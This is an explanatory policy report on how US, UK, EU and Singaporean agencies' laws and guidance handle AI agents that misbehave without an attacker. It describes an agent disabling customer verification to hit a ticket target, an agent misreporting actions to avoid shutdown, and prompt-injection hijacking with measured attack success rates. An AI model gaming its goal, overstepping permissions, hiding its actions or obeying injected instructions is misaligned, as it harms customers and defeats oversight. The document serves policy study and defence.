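# How US, UK, EU and Singaporean security agencies treat AI agents that misbehave without an attacker

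## What it means for agent misbehavior to be in scope

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Where a chatbot would only answer a customer's question about a refund, an agent can open the customer's account, issue the refund and close the ticket. Organizations now use agents to sort email, write software and install updates, which gives the agents enough access to do serious damage.

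An AI agent can misbehave because an attacker has taken control of it, or because it pursues an objective that its developers and users never intended. Cybersecurity agencies developed around the threat of hostile people breaking into computer systems, so they are used to the first case, but the second is not obviously part of their work. Agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore all had to take a position on the second case, openly or by implication, when they issued guidance on agents in 2025 and 2026.

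An agency's position on scope affects what companies prepare for. A company will test for the problems its national agency tells it to guard against and rehearse its response to them, but it may well make nobody responsible for the rest. By August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was publishing interim advice on agents after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorized, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

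### The terms

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a government body that tests AI models. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it choose among actions. CAISI asked only about agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves, such as altering a database or sending a payment.

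An agent can misbehave because people stated its goal badly. The fullest account of this problem is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six security agencies in five countries wrote it together, including the NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In one of its examples, an agent has the task of maximizing a system's uptime. Security updates require reboots, which reduce uptime, so the agent might disable the updates and leave the system easier to break into.

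This is specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Misalignment is the wider term, for any AI system pursuing objectives that its developers or users did not intend. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors also raise the possibility of an agent misreporting its own actions to avoid a shutdown. Such an agent would be misaligned whether or not it was gaming a target. An agent can also make a plain error, such as inventing a fact or misreading a request, without pursuing a wrong objective. Agencies do not always separate error from misalignment. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), mentions "unauthorised or erroneous actions", which is broad enough to cover both.

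Agent hijacking means making an agent act for an attacker. The attacker usually does this through indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, a file or a web page that the agent will read. This works because, as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, the model generally receives the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted outside data in one combined input, with nothing clearly separating them.

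CAISI measured how often agent hijacking succeeds. It used AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that gives an agent an ordinary task, such as handling a user's email, and plants an attack in the data. The agent counts as hijacked if it carries out the attacker's task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that CAISI developed for that model with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) succeeded 81% of the time. Over a set of five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

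The model is old and the percentages are out of date, but the scoring rule is still useful. A test like this counts only harm that somebody planted. If the agent had deleted the user's files on its own initiative, the hijacking score would not have changed. An agency can therefore have a mature program for measuring hijacking and still know nothing about how often an *uncompromised* model does damage, meaning one that no attacker has hijacked, poisoned through its training data or fitted with a hidden backdoor.

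Information security protects three properties of data: confidentiality (the data stay secret), integrity (they stay correct) and availability (people can reach them when needed). None of these is defined in terms of an attacker. A clerk's typing mistake damages integrity, and a flooded server room damages availability. An agency can therefore bring a misaligned agent into scope just by pointing to the damage the agent does to any of these properties.

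### One support queue, three causes

In a hypothetical example, a phone company with 4,000 open support tickets tells an agent to cut the backlog. The agent can look up accounts, change them and close tickets. Before the agent can open an account, an access check sends a code to the customer's phone to confirm that the person asking owns the account. Many customers never respond, so their tickets stay open. The agent's login also lets it change the access check's settings, because whoever set up the login chose an administrator role to save time.

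The agent switches off the access check one afternoon, and by evening the backlog has halved. In that time, a stranger has asked for and received a customer's call records, which is a loss of confidentiality. Another stranger has moved someone's number to a new SIM card. This is a loss of integrity, because the company's records now name the wrong holder, and a loss of availability, because the real owner's phone has lost service.

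Suppose first that an attacker hid an instruction in one of the tickets, in white text on a white background below an ordinary complaint. The instruction was to disable the access check before continuing. The agent read the ticket and complied, which makes this a hijacking.

Or suppose that a temporary worker on the support desk told the agent to clear the ticket queue and turn the check off. She was allowed to give the agent tickets but not to change security settings, though the agent itself could change them. Security engineers call this a confused deputy: a trusted program that uses its own privileges for somebody who doesn't have them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a similar case, in which a malicious insider asks an agent that installs patches to clean up the firewall logs as well. The temporary worker, however, may have no malicious intent and simply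 want to finish her work.

Now suppose no ticket contained anything unusual and nobody mentioned the access check. The agent was told to reduce the number of open tickets. Tickets waiting for a code stayed open, so the agent removed the wait, which it was able to do.

The customers' losses are the same in every version, and the log may well be too. It shows the time, the name of the agent's account, the setting that changed and the word "success". The agencies make this point about the confused deputy, where the audit logs "appear legitimate" because a trusted identity performed the action. They recommend keeping prompts, tool calls and the agent's internal reasoning, which might help an investigator find the white text or the temp's message, but they warn that such logs get very large and contain a lot of repetition. If the agent took the shortcut, there is no culprit to find. An investigator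 would reach that conclusion largely by ruling out everything else, and could wrongly reach it when an attack was well hidden.

Only the case where the agent takes a shortcut to its goal tests whether misbehavior without an attacker is in scope. In that case there is no intruder, the user was entitled to set the goal, and the model is the one the company bought. A hidden instruction, by contrast, is an attack, and a request from somebody without the right to make it is an authorization failure, which security staff have dealt with since computers first had user accounts. An agency can cover both of these without taking a position on misalignment.

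The principle of least privilege, which limits every account to the permissions that its task requires, would have prevented all three versions, because the agent would never have had the right to change the access check. That is a good reason for agencies to put least privilege near the top of their advice. But agents need some permissions to be useful, and they can take shortcuts within them. This agent could also have cut the backlog by closing tickets unread. The distinction between the three versions still matters because, beyond least privilege, they need different remedies. Filtering out malicious text does not prevent a shortcut, and neither does checking who made the request. It would help to test the agent beforehand for ways in which it might satisfy the instruction but defeat its purpose, though few people who had only attackers in mind would think of doing so.

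### Four possible answers

An agency's guidance can stand in one of four relations to the shortcut.

An agency may *exclude* agent misbehavior that involves no attacker, either explicitly or by defining its subject as attacks, so that every risk it lists requires an attacker.

An agency's guidance may cover the shortcut *by effect*. Here the agency asks organizations to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability against harm in general, and a misaligned agent falls within the guidance because it causes such harm, as a flood does. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), a discussion paper by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) and the AI safety research organization FAR.AI, can be read this way. It holds that AI security must extend to agents' new abilities in order to protect those three properties. On that sentence alone, the phone company's losses count whatever caused them.

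An agency may *name* such misbehavior as a risk, as CAISI did in its request for information. One of the request's three categories of risk is that "uncompromised models" may threaten confidentiality, availability or integrity, for instance through specification gaming. The request was meant to gather ideas from the public, so one would not expect it to prescribe remedies.

Or it may name the risk and give controls aimed at it. The six agencies' advice to use adversarial testing to detect specification gaming qualifies, but least privilege does not, since an agency would recommend it anyway. Some controls are harder to classify. For example, the same agencies suggest comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved list before it acts, which might catch a shortcut or a hijacking. It seems fair to count such a control if the agencies recommending it connect it with the agent's own behavior.

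These answers show whether an agency's guidance covers agents that misbehave without an attacker, not how well it protects the companies that follow it. An agency that considered only attackers might still give strict advice on permissions. A company that followed that advice could fare better in the phone company's situation than one whose agency discussed misalignment at length but was vague about permissions.

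The words an agency uses are a poor guide to whether it means misbehavior without an attacker. "Unintended" sounds like a word for misalignment, but CAISI uses it to describe hijacking, where an attacker makes the agent take "unintended, harmful actions" that the user did not intend. "Rogue" is more misleading, because under the heading "Rogue agents", the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors discuss agents that an attacker has compromised, through means such as stolen credentials or a tampered supply chain. The agencies do worry about agents acting on their own, but a reader who looked only at that paragraph would conclude that they do not.

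### Four places to look

Guidance of this kind usually has a scope clause, a list of risks, a list of controls and instructions for handling incidents. These parts can differ on whether the shortcut is in scope, as they do in the six agencies' joint guidance.

The agencies' scope clause covers threats, vulnerabilities and "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour", which is broad enough to include the shortcut but doesn't mention it. Their list of risks includes goal misalignment, with the uptime example, and their controls include testing for specification gaming. For incident response, however, they tell organizations to prepare procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise". In the shortcut version of the example, nobody compromised the agent. A response team whose plan followed that wording would search for an intruder, find none, and have no next step.

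Elsewhere the agencies do advise organizations to be able to roll an agent back to known good behavior when it becomes unpredictable, which makes the omission less serious. Rolling back would not help the phone company much, because the earlier version of the agent has the same model, instruction and administrator's login, and may eventually find the same shortcut.

The announcement of CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to Singapore's guidelines on securing AI, contains a smaller mismatch. CSA says users need to trust that AI "functions as originally intended", and a shortcut breaks that trust. Its example of risk assessment, however, is to map an agent's workflow and look for points that "threat actors" could exploit. Someone who mapped the phone company's workflow this way might notice the administrator's role, but only by imagining an attacker who would use it.

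Any explanation of why parts of the same document differ in how they treat agent misbehavior is partly guesswork. Authors write a scope clause to be broad, and they can fill a risk list from the research literature. Controls and incident procedures more often come from existing security practice, which developed to deal with intruders. Whatever the reason, judging a document by one part can be badly misleading, and where the parts differ, it is better to say so than to average them.

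### The bodies compared

Only some of the bodies that write about agents are security agencies. The table separates those whose main job is to defend computer systems, or help others defend them, from those that set standards, test models or regulate.

| | Security agencies | Standards, testing and regulatory bodies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA, which protects civilian government networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure | CAISI, which tests models and develops best practice inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
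| United Kingdom | NCSC, the public-facing cyber arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ | AISI, which tests advanced AI models for the government |
| European Union | ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency; BSI, Germany's federal office for information security; ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency | The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act |
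| Singapore | CSA, the national cybersecurity agency | IMDA, which regulates telecoms and media, promotes the digital economy and wrote the country's governance framework for agents |

ENISA differs somewhat from the other security agencies because it mostly advises and coordinates, while national bodies such as BSI and ANSSI handle defense. Australia is outside the comparison, although its Signals Directorate published the joint guidance.

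In Britain, the AI institute and the cyber security agency work in sequence. AISI reported on an incident in a test in August 2026, and the NCSC then published advice on managing the cyber risk of agents, according to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The American agencies are less closely linked. CAISI can call misaligned objectives a security risk, as it did in January 2026, without committing CISA to anything.

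## Mandates, safety institutes and security guidance in 2025

At the start of 2025, no security agency in this comparison had its own guidance on AI agents. Laws defined the agencies' field, and some agencies had general advice on AI security. Governments had also set up AI safety institutes, whose work included studying whether AI systems might escape human control. Two of the institutes were about to drop the word "safety" from their names.

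### What the law counts as a threat or an incident

An agency can publish advice without a statutory definition. The definitions matter mostly when it wants to demand a report, investigate or give an order, because the facts must then fit the statute's wording. The phone company example, in which an agent switches off an access check to clear its backlog, is a good test of that wording.

| Agency | Decisive words | Does the shortcut fit? |
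|---|---|---|
| CISA | "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system | Poorly, though a neighboring definition is wider |
| NSA | "known or suspected compromise or otherwise unauthorized access" | Doubtful, since the agent used a valid login |
| NCSC | "accidental or malicious events" | Yes, if it harms systems that the rules cover |
| ENISA | "any potential circumstance, event or action" | Yes |
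| CSA | "carried out without lawful authority" | Only if the agent lacked that authority |

None of these phrases requires the actor to be human. The American and Singaporean ones mostly depend on authorization, while the British and European ones depend on damage.

In Title 6 of the US Code, which contains CISA's definitions, Congress defined a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. This easily covers an attacker who hides an instruction in a ticket. The word "effort" would have to be stretched to cover the damage done by the phone company's agent, because the agent caused it while trying to close tickets.

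The same title defines cybersecurity *risk* more broadly, to include consequences of "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, degradation, disruption, modification, or destruction". When a stranger receives a customer's call records, that is an unauthorized disclosure, whatever the cause. Congress mentioned terrorism as one possible cause but did not require the cause to be hostile.

CISA also runs an operations center, whose functions under Title 6 include sharing "cyber threat indicators" across government and industry. These indicators include information about "a method of defeating a security control", a phrase that doesn't mention an attacker, so CISA could probably circulate a warning about the shortcut. They also include ways of causing a user with legitimate access to defeat a control "unwittingly", which would describe the hidden instruction fairly well if an agent counted as a user.

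Under US law, an incident must jeopardize information or systems "without lawful authority". The incident-reporting provisions of Title 6 exclude any occurrence that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardizes them. If staff stopped the agent moments before it switched off the access check, they would have no cyber incident to report.

It is hard to say whether an agent has lawful authority when it uses a login that its own company gave it. The login allowed the agent to change the setting, but nobody wanted it changed. The US Supreme Court read a related phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant with valid access to a license-plate database had looked up a plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access under the federal computer crime statute, because he was entitled to obtain that information for other purposes. By the same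 reasoning, the phone company's agent had authority to change the setting. But *Van Buren* was about criminal liability and does not settle what CISA may treat as an incident.

The National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, has a narrower job in cyber defense. It oversees the security of "national security systems", which include computers that hold classified information or support military and intelligence missions. In 2025 its role rested partly on the White House's *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022), which required federal agencies to report a compromise of these systems or unauthorized access to them. This requirement did not obviously cover damage done by an AI agent acting within its permissions.

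The NSA's power to give emergency orders was broader. Its director could act on intelligence about an adversary, but also on a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or incident that seriously endangered a system. An agent with an administrator's login and a badly stated goal might well count as a vulnerability. So the NSA could have ordered somebody to shut off an agent that nobody had attacked, even though it might never have received a report about it.

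President Trump replaced this memorandum on June 12, 2026, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*. The White House's new *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* keeps the emergency power but gives the NSA 60 days to recommend new reporting standards. Its stated aim is protection from "sophisticated adversaries", which doesn't suggest that accidents were the main concern.

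Britain's NCSC has no statute of its own. It is part of GCHQ, whose functions Parliament set out in the *Intelligence Services Act 1994*. One function is to advise the government, other organizations and the general public on cryptography and "other matters relating to the protection of information and other material". The Act restricts GCHQ's interception work to purposes such as national security and serious crime, but not its advice. The NCSC can therefore advise companies about misaligned agents and accidents as freely as about foreign intelligence services.

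According to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, the NCSC is also the national incident response team under Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations. These cover operators of essential services such as energy and water. An incident under the regulations is any event that actually harms the security of the systems concerned. The Northern Ireland Department of Finance tells operators in its guidance that accidents count as well as malicious acts.

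The NCSC's public advice service, *Where to Report a Cyber Incident*, opens with denial of service, malware, ransomware and phishing, all of which are attacks. But only one of the four entries in the list that follows contains the word "malicious". The list includes breaches of a security policy that affect a system's integrity or availability, and changes to software without the owner's consent. The shortcut plausibly fits both of these.

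The UK government wanted to extend the reporting rules through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Its factsheet, *Incident reporting* (2025), says that under the existing rules an attacker can break into a network and wait there without anyone having to report it. All the factsheet's examples are attacks, but the proposed criteria don't require one. For most operators, an incident must have harmed the operation or security of the relevant systems, its impact must be significant or likely to become so, and the impact must fall in the UK. Operators would notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. An operator could therefore have to report an incident caused by its own AI agent taking a shortcut, though the people who drafted the examples don't seem to have considered such a case.

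The Commons was still considering Lords amendments to the Bill on November 24, 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). By then the government had proposed an amendment on AI cyber incidents, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported.

The NCSC is not a regulator. In a brochure on incidents, it assures victims that it may disclose the information they provide only for its own functions, not for regulatory ones. This might reassure a company whose own AI agent has misbehaved.

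ENISA has the broadest definition of the five. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/881* (2019) defines a cyber threat as anything that could "damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely impact" network and information systems, their users or "other persons". The definition doesn't mention authorization or intent, and it includes effects on the phone company's customers even if they are not users. For incidents, the regulation refers to the EU's directive on network security. The current version of that directive, as given in Springlex's unofficial copy, *Article 6 Definitions*, defines an incident as "an event compromising" the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, which includes accidents.

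ENISA is mainly an advisory body and has far less power than this breadth suggests. It helps member states with serious incidents when they ask, and it must avoid duplicating their work. Member states remain responsible for national security. One of ENISA's tasks is to analyze emerging technologies, so it could have written about misaligned agents in 2025 without permission, but it could not have made companies do anything about them. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the European Commission's proposed replacement for the regulation, begins its justification with the rise in cyberattacks.

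Singapore's law is the hardest to apply to the shortcut. The *Cybersecurity Act 2018* defines cybersecurity as the state in which a computer is "protected from unauthorised access or attack" and, because of that state, remains available and keeps its integrity. Availability therefore matters to the definition as a result of keeping intruders out, whereas elsewhere it matters regardless of the threat. Under the Act, a person also does not provide a cybersecurity service merely by managing a network to keep it available or improve its performance.

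The definitions of threat and incident add the phrase "without lawful authority". An incident is "an act or activity" without such authority that harms a computer's cybersecurity, and a threat is one that may imminently do so. A lawyer could argue that the phone company never gave its agent authority to remove a safeguard, and another could reply that the company gave it an administrator's login and a target. Singapore amended the Act in 2024 to extend CSA's oversight to more organizations, but Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still gives the same definition of an incident.

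The wording matters in practice because CSA has legal powers. Owners of critical information infrastructure, the computer systems behind essential services, must report certain incidents to it. *Overview of Legislations on Cybersecurity, Personal Data Protection & Computer Misuse*, CSA's handbook on the law, explains that the agency can also investigate. CSA can still publish voluntary advice on a wider subject, but it would have a weaker legal basis for investigating a company whose agent had simply pursued its goal too well.

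### Safety institutes and the politics of 2025

Governments had largely left the study of misaligned AI to their safety institutes. In 2025 the political mood turned against the word "safety", especially in Washington. At a summit in Paris in February, US Vice President JD Vance told other governments that nobody would win the AI future by hand-wringing about safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration.

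Three days later, on February 14, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but he described its purpose as protecting citizens from people who would use AI against them, which leaves out AI systems that do harm without an attacker.

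The institute changed its name and dropped some topics, but it continued to study misalignment. In April it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI models have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers without human help. Its May research agenda still included *loss of control*, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems pursue the objectives people intend.

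At least one person close to the institute, its security lead Tom Pepper, was already treating the shortcut as a security problem. Pepper was also a partner at a consultancy, Avella Security, and his *When AI Goes Off Script* (Pepper, 2025) was an opinion piece rather than official guidance. It described a hypothetical company that tells an agent to improve its customer service response times. The agent might bypass user verification to do so, which is very nearly what the phone company's agent did. Pepper wanted companies to test an agent's behavior in realistic conditions, watch it in real time and be able to switch it off, which are sensible remedies for a system that nobody has attacked.

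The institute had weak formal ties to the NCSC. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute connected the two. Both were partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government had announced in November 2024. The February announcement also said that the institute would build on the NCSC's expertise. These ties gave researchers on loss of control a route to the NCSC staff who write advice for companies, but did not oblige those staff to use the researchers' findings.

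The change went deeper in the United States, where Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained in his statement that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He told CAISI to agree on voluntary tests with AI companies, to look for backdoors and other covert malicious behavior in foreign systems, and to concentrate on demonstrable risks. His examples of these risks included cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but he did not mention misaligned objectives. He also wanted CAISI to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad.

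MeriTalk, a government technology trade publication, later described a push by the Trump administration to shift NIST's AI work from existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) to security practices and measurement. It reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July 2025 that NIST should move from evaluating risks to developing standards and measurements.

The law behind the institute's work did not change when the institute was renamed. In January 2026, CAISI cited a statute on best practices for AI systems, "including their safety and robustness to adversarial attacks", as the authority for its work on agents. Congress therefore included safety as well as resistance to attack.

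The White House's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, and that this makes AI hard to predict and so hard to use in defense. To address this, it proposed a research program on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

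Under the plan, CISA, the civilian cyber agency, was to revise its playbooks for responding to cyber incidents to account for AI. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, was to work with CAISI to set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats. The administration took unpredictable AI seriously, but mostly as a subject for researchers. The plan included no instruction for CISA to treat a misaligned model as an incident.

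CAISI had no authority over CISA or the NSA, and they had none over it. The closest thing to a standing link was a task force on testing AI for national security, which CAISI set up under its old name in November 2024 with both agencies as members. NIST's ordinary standards are another link, because NSPM-12 makes the relevant ones a minimum for national security systems unless the responsible committee decides otherwise.

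The EU did not rename its AI safety unit, which was part of the Commission's AI Office. The office represented the Union in the international network of safety institutes and was preparing to supervise the largest AI models under the AI Act, which gave it legal powers that neither the British nor the American institute had. European politics was still moving toward competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI investment and said it would withdraw its proposed AI liability directive.

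The AI Office is part of the Commission and ENISA is a separate agency, so neither directs the other. ENISA's founding regulation makes it an adviser on EU cyber policy, and a recital of the AI Act (an explanatory passage before the binding articles) says the Commission should cooperate with ENISA on the cybersecurity of AI. This arrangement could plausibly leave misalignment to the AI Office, even though ENISA's own definition of a threat is broad enough to include it.

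In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI Safety Institute. The center's public funders were IMDA (the digital regulator) and the National Research Foundation. CSA, the cyber agency, was not a founding sponsor, so the institute's closest tie was to IMDA.

Singapore was also the country most willing to keep discussing safety. In April 2025 it hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities followed in May. The Singapore Consensus divides the research into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after deployment. It treats loss of control as a risk that researchers should learn to measure. American and Chinese researchers both contributed, which was notable that spring. But the agenda contains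 no immediate steps for companies, and it created no duties for CSA.

### The guidance then in force

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published on January 31, 2025, came closest to a general rulebook. The technology department wrote the voluntary code with the NCSC. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal.

The Code focuses on attackers from the start. It justifies separate rules for AI by citing data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and similar dangers, and the examples it gives developers for threat modelling are also attacks. The testing principle has the same focus. For instance, developers should check that a model's outputs do not help users reverse-engineer it. A tester who completed these checks might never test whether the system could meet its target in a harmful way.

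The Code's controls are less focused on attackers. It asks developers and operators to build systems that can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures of the AI system itself. They should give the system only the permissions it needs, make sure people can oversee it, and monitor its behavior over time for anomalies, including those that no attacker caused. The Code also asks for tested incident and recovery plans, which it does not limit to attacks. The incident procedures in the 2026 joint guidance are narrower, as they are for "agent compromise".

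By the standard set out earlier, the Code covers the shortcut *by effect*. A company that followed it would probably have removed the administrator's role and might have noticed the missing access check sooner. But the Code does not list misaligned objectives as a risk, and "AI system failure" is an odd description of an agent that did exactly what its instruction rewarded.

The Code mattered outside Britain because ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification on it. ETSI published the specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, with the same 13 principles and detailed provisions under each, and later made it a European standard, EN 304 223. The specification has the same strengths and the same gap as the Code, so a French or German company that adopted it in 2025 would in effect have adopted the British position on scope.

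Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce and colleagues published NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2e2025), in March 2025. One of its authors came from the UK institute. The taxonomy sorts attacks by when they happen in a model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the goals include making a system unavailable, corrupting its output, extracting private data and getting around its restrictions on misuse.

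The taxonomy discusses agents, including their exposure to hijacking through indirect prompt injection. But it classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and knowledge, so it excludes the shortcut by definition, because the shortcut involves no attacker.

NIST's taxonomy is about attacks, so its focus on attackers is not a defect. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats safety and reliability as separate qualities of a trustworthy system, alongside being "secure and resilient". But a security team looking for NIST's advice on threats to AI would naturally turn to the taxonomy, and a team that used only the taxonomy would plan only for attackers. CAISI later listed both documents as resources on agent security.

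*AI Data Security*, the last of the 2025 documents, appeared on May 22. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center produced it with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers the data used to train and run AI systems and groups the risks under the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and *data drift*.

Data drift occurs when the data a model receives gradually stop resembling the data it learned from. For example, a model trained on last year's customer complaints may misjudge this year's because the company has changed its products. This involves no tampering, but for this one risk the agencies treated an accident as they would normally treat an attack. They covered drift in a security document and recommended remedies such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs and retraining it on newer data.

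That is a useful precedent, but it does not cover the shortcut the phone company's agent took. The agent had accurate data about its tickets, and nobody had poisoned the model or let it go stale. Better data would, if anything, have shown the agent more precisely which safeguard was holding up the queue. The sheet deals only with data, so it does not cover misaligned agents, though it does not rule them out either.

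The agencies' advice on telling drift from poisoning does not apply here either. They say drift usually develops slowly, so a sudden fall in a model's performance is a reason to suspect tampering. The phone company's agent changed one setting in one afternoon, so an investigator following this advice would start by looking for an intruder.

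## European Union rules and guidance, July 2025 to late 2026

The European Union roughly divides the subject between the AI Office and cybersecurity agencies. Since 2025 it has had detailed rules on AI models that escape human control, and the companies that build the largest models answer to the AI Office under them. The cybersecurity agencies have written mostly about attackers. The two areas overlap somewhat, since the AI Office's rules also cover attackers and at least one cybersecurity agency has written about harm that involves no attacker. The division also leaves a gap in coverage of organizations that deploy agents.

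### Errors, attackers and alignment in the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be both robust and secure, and treats these as different duties.

The robustness duty covers failures that occur without an attacker. A system must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from its interaction with people or other systems. Suggested remedies include backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, the developer must also guard against feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

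The cybersecurity duty is about "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. In the phone company example, the attacker who hides an instruction in a support ticket fits this description exactly. The temporary worker who tells the agent to switch off the access check fits it less well, because she works for the company and is allowed to give the agent tickets.

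The shortcut doesn't clearly fall under either duty. There is no third party, and it is debatable whether there is an error, because no component malfunctioned and the agent reduced the number of open tickets as instructed. However, one of the Act's recitals explains the robustness duty as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" that results from a system's limitations, which describes the shortcut rather well. Read with this recital, Article 15 probably covers the shortcut *by effect*.

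The cybersecurity paragraph in the European Commission's text lists the AI-specific vulnerabilities that developers should address, starting with data poisoning and ending with "model flaws". That last phrase probably means flaws that somebody could exploit, because every other item on the list is an attack. A lawyer might still argue that it covers agents that misbehave without an attacker, since a model can have flaws even if nobody attacks it. The Commission's summary of the article, which has no legal force, omits the phrase.

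The Act sets separate duties for errors and for attackers, but the same developer must meet both, and mostly the same national market regulators enforce them. Neither duty would have helped the phone company much, because a customer support agent is probably not a high-risk system, and the high-risk duties had not begun to apply by late 2026.

The rules for models are in a different part of the Act. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and give the models adequate cybersecurity protection. The article does not mention human control or alignment.

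Those words appear in recital 110, which gives examples of systemic risk. The examples include deliberate misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves. The binding article requires developers to deal with systemic risks but does not say that misalignment can cause one.

The Act also defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. A few leaked call records at one phone company fall far short of that definition, but the same tendency to remove safeguards might meet it in a model that thousands of companies used.

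### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turned the recital's phrase into a list of tasks. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter, which appeared in July 2025. The EU code is voluntary, like the British code of practice from January 2025, but it has more legal weight because developers who sign it can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55, although following it isn't conclusive proof.

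The chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess, as CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, notes in its summary. They are loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of people's beliefs or behavior.

The EU code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment with human intent or values, deception, self-replication, a model's resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking, none of which requires an attacker.

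By this definition, though, the phone company did not lose control of its agent, because its staff could have stopped it at any point in the afternoon had they noticed what it was doing. The shortcut is a case of misalignment with human intent, which the EU code treats as a source of systemic risk rather than a systemic risk itself. The code therefore covers misalignment in more depth than most security guidance, but more narrowly. It discusses at length the possibility that misaligned models will one day be impossible to stop, and gives less attention to misaligned agents that people could stop but don't.

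The sources of risk include ten propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways, as opposed to abilities it may never use. The list starts with misalignment with human intent, followed by misalignment with human values, and later includes "power-seeking" and collusion with other AI models. Hallucination and unreliable performance have their own entries, so the list separates plain error from misalignment.

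One of the ten is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the model's place would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people it affects. This may be the best description of the shortcut in any of the EU documents. A human clerk who turned off the access check to clear a queue would have disregarded the customers' right to keep their records private, and the agent did the same.

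### What developers must assess and report

A signatory has to develop scenarios in which each risk could occur, test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and monitor the model after release. The drafters called part of this work "risk modelling". They explain in the glossary that they avoided the usual term, "threat modelling", because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. They evidently expected security specialists to assume it referred to adversaries.

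The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behavior. They should also give the model the kind of tools and scaffolding customers will give it, which matters particularly for agents. Testers must reduce the chance that the model deliberately does badly or deceives them in other ways. As a rule, outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

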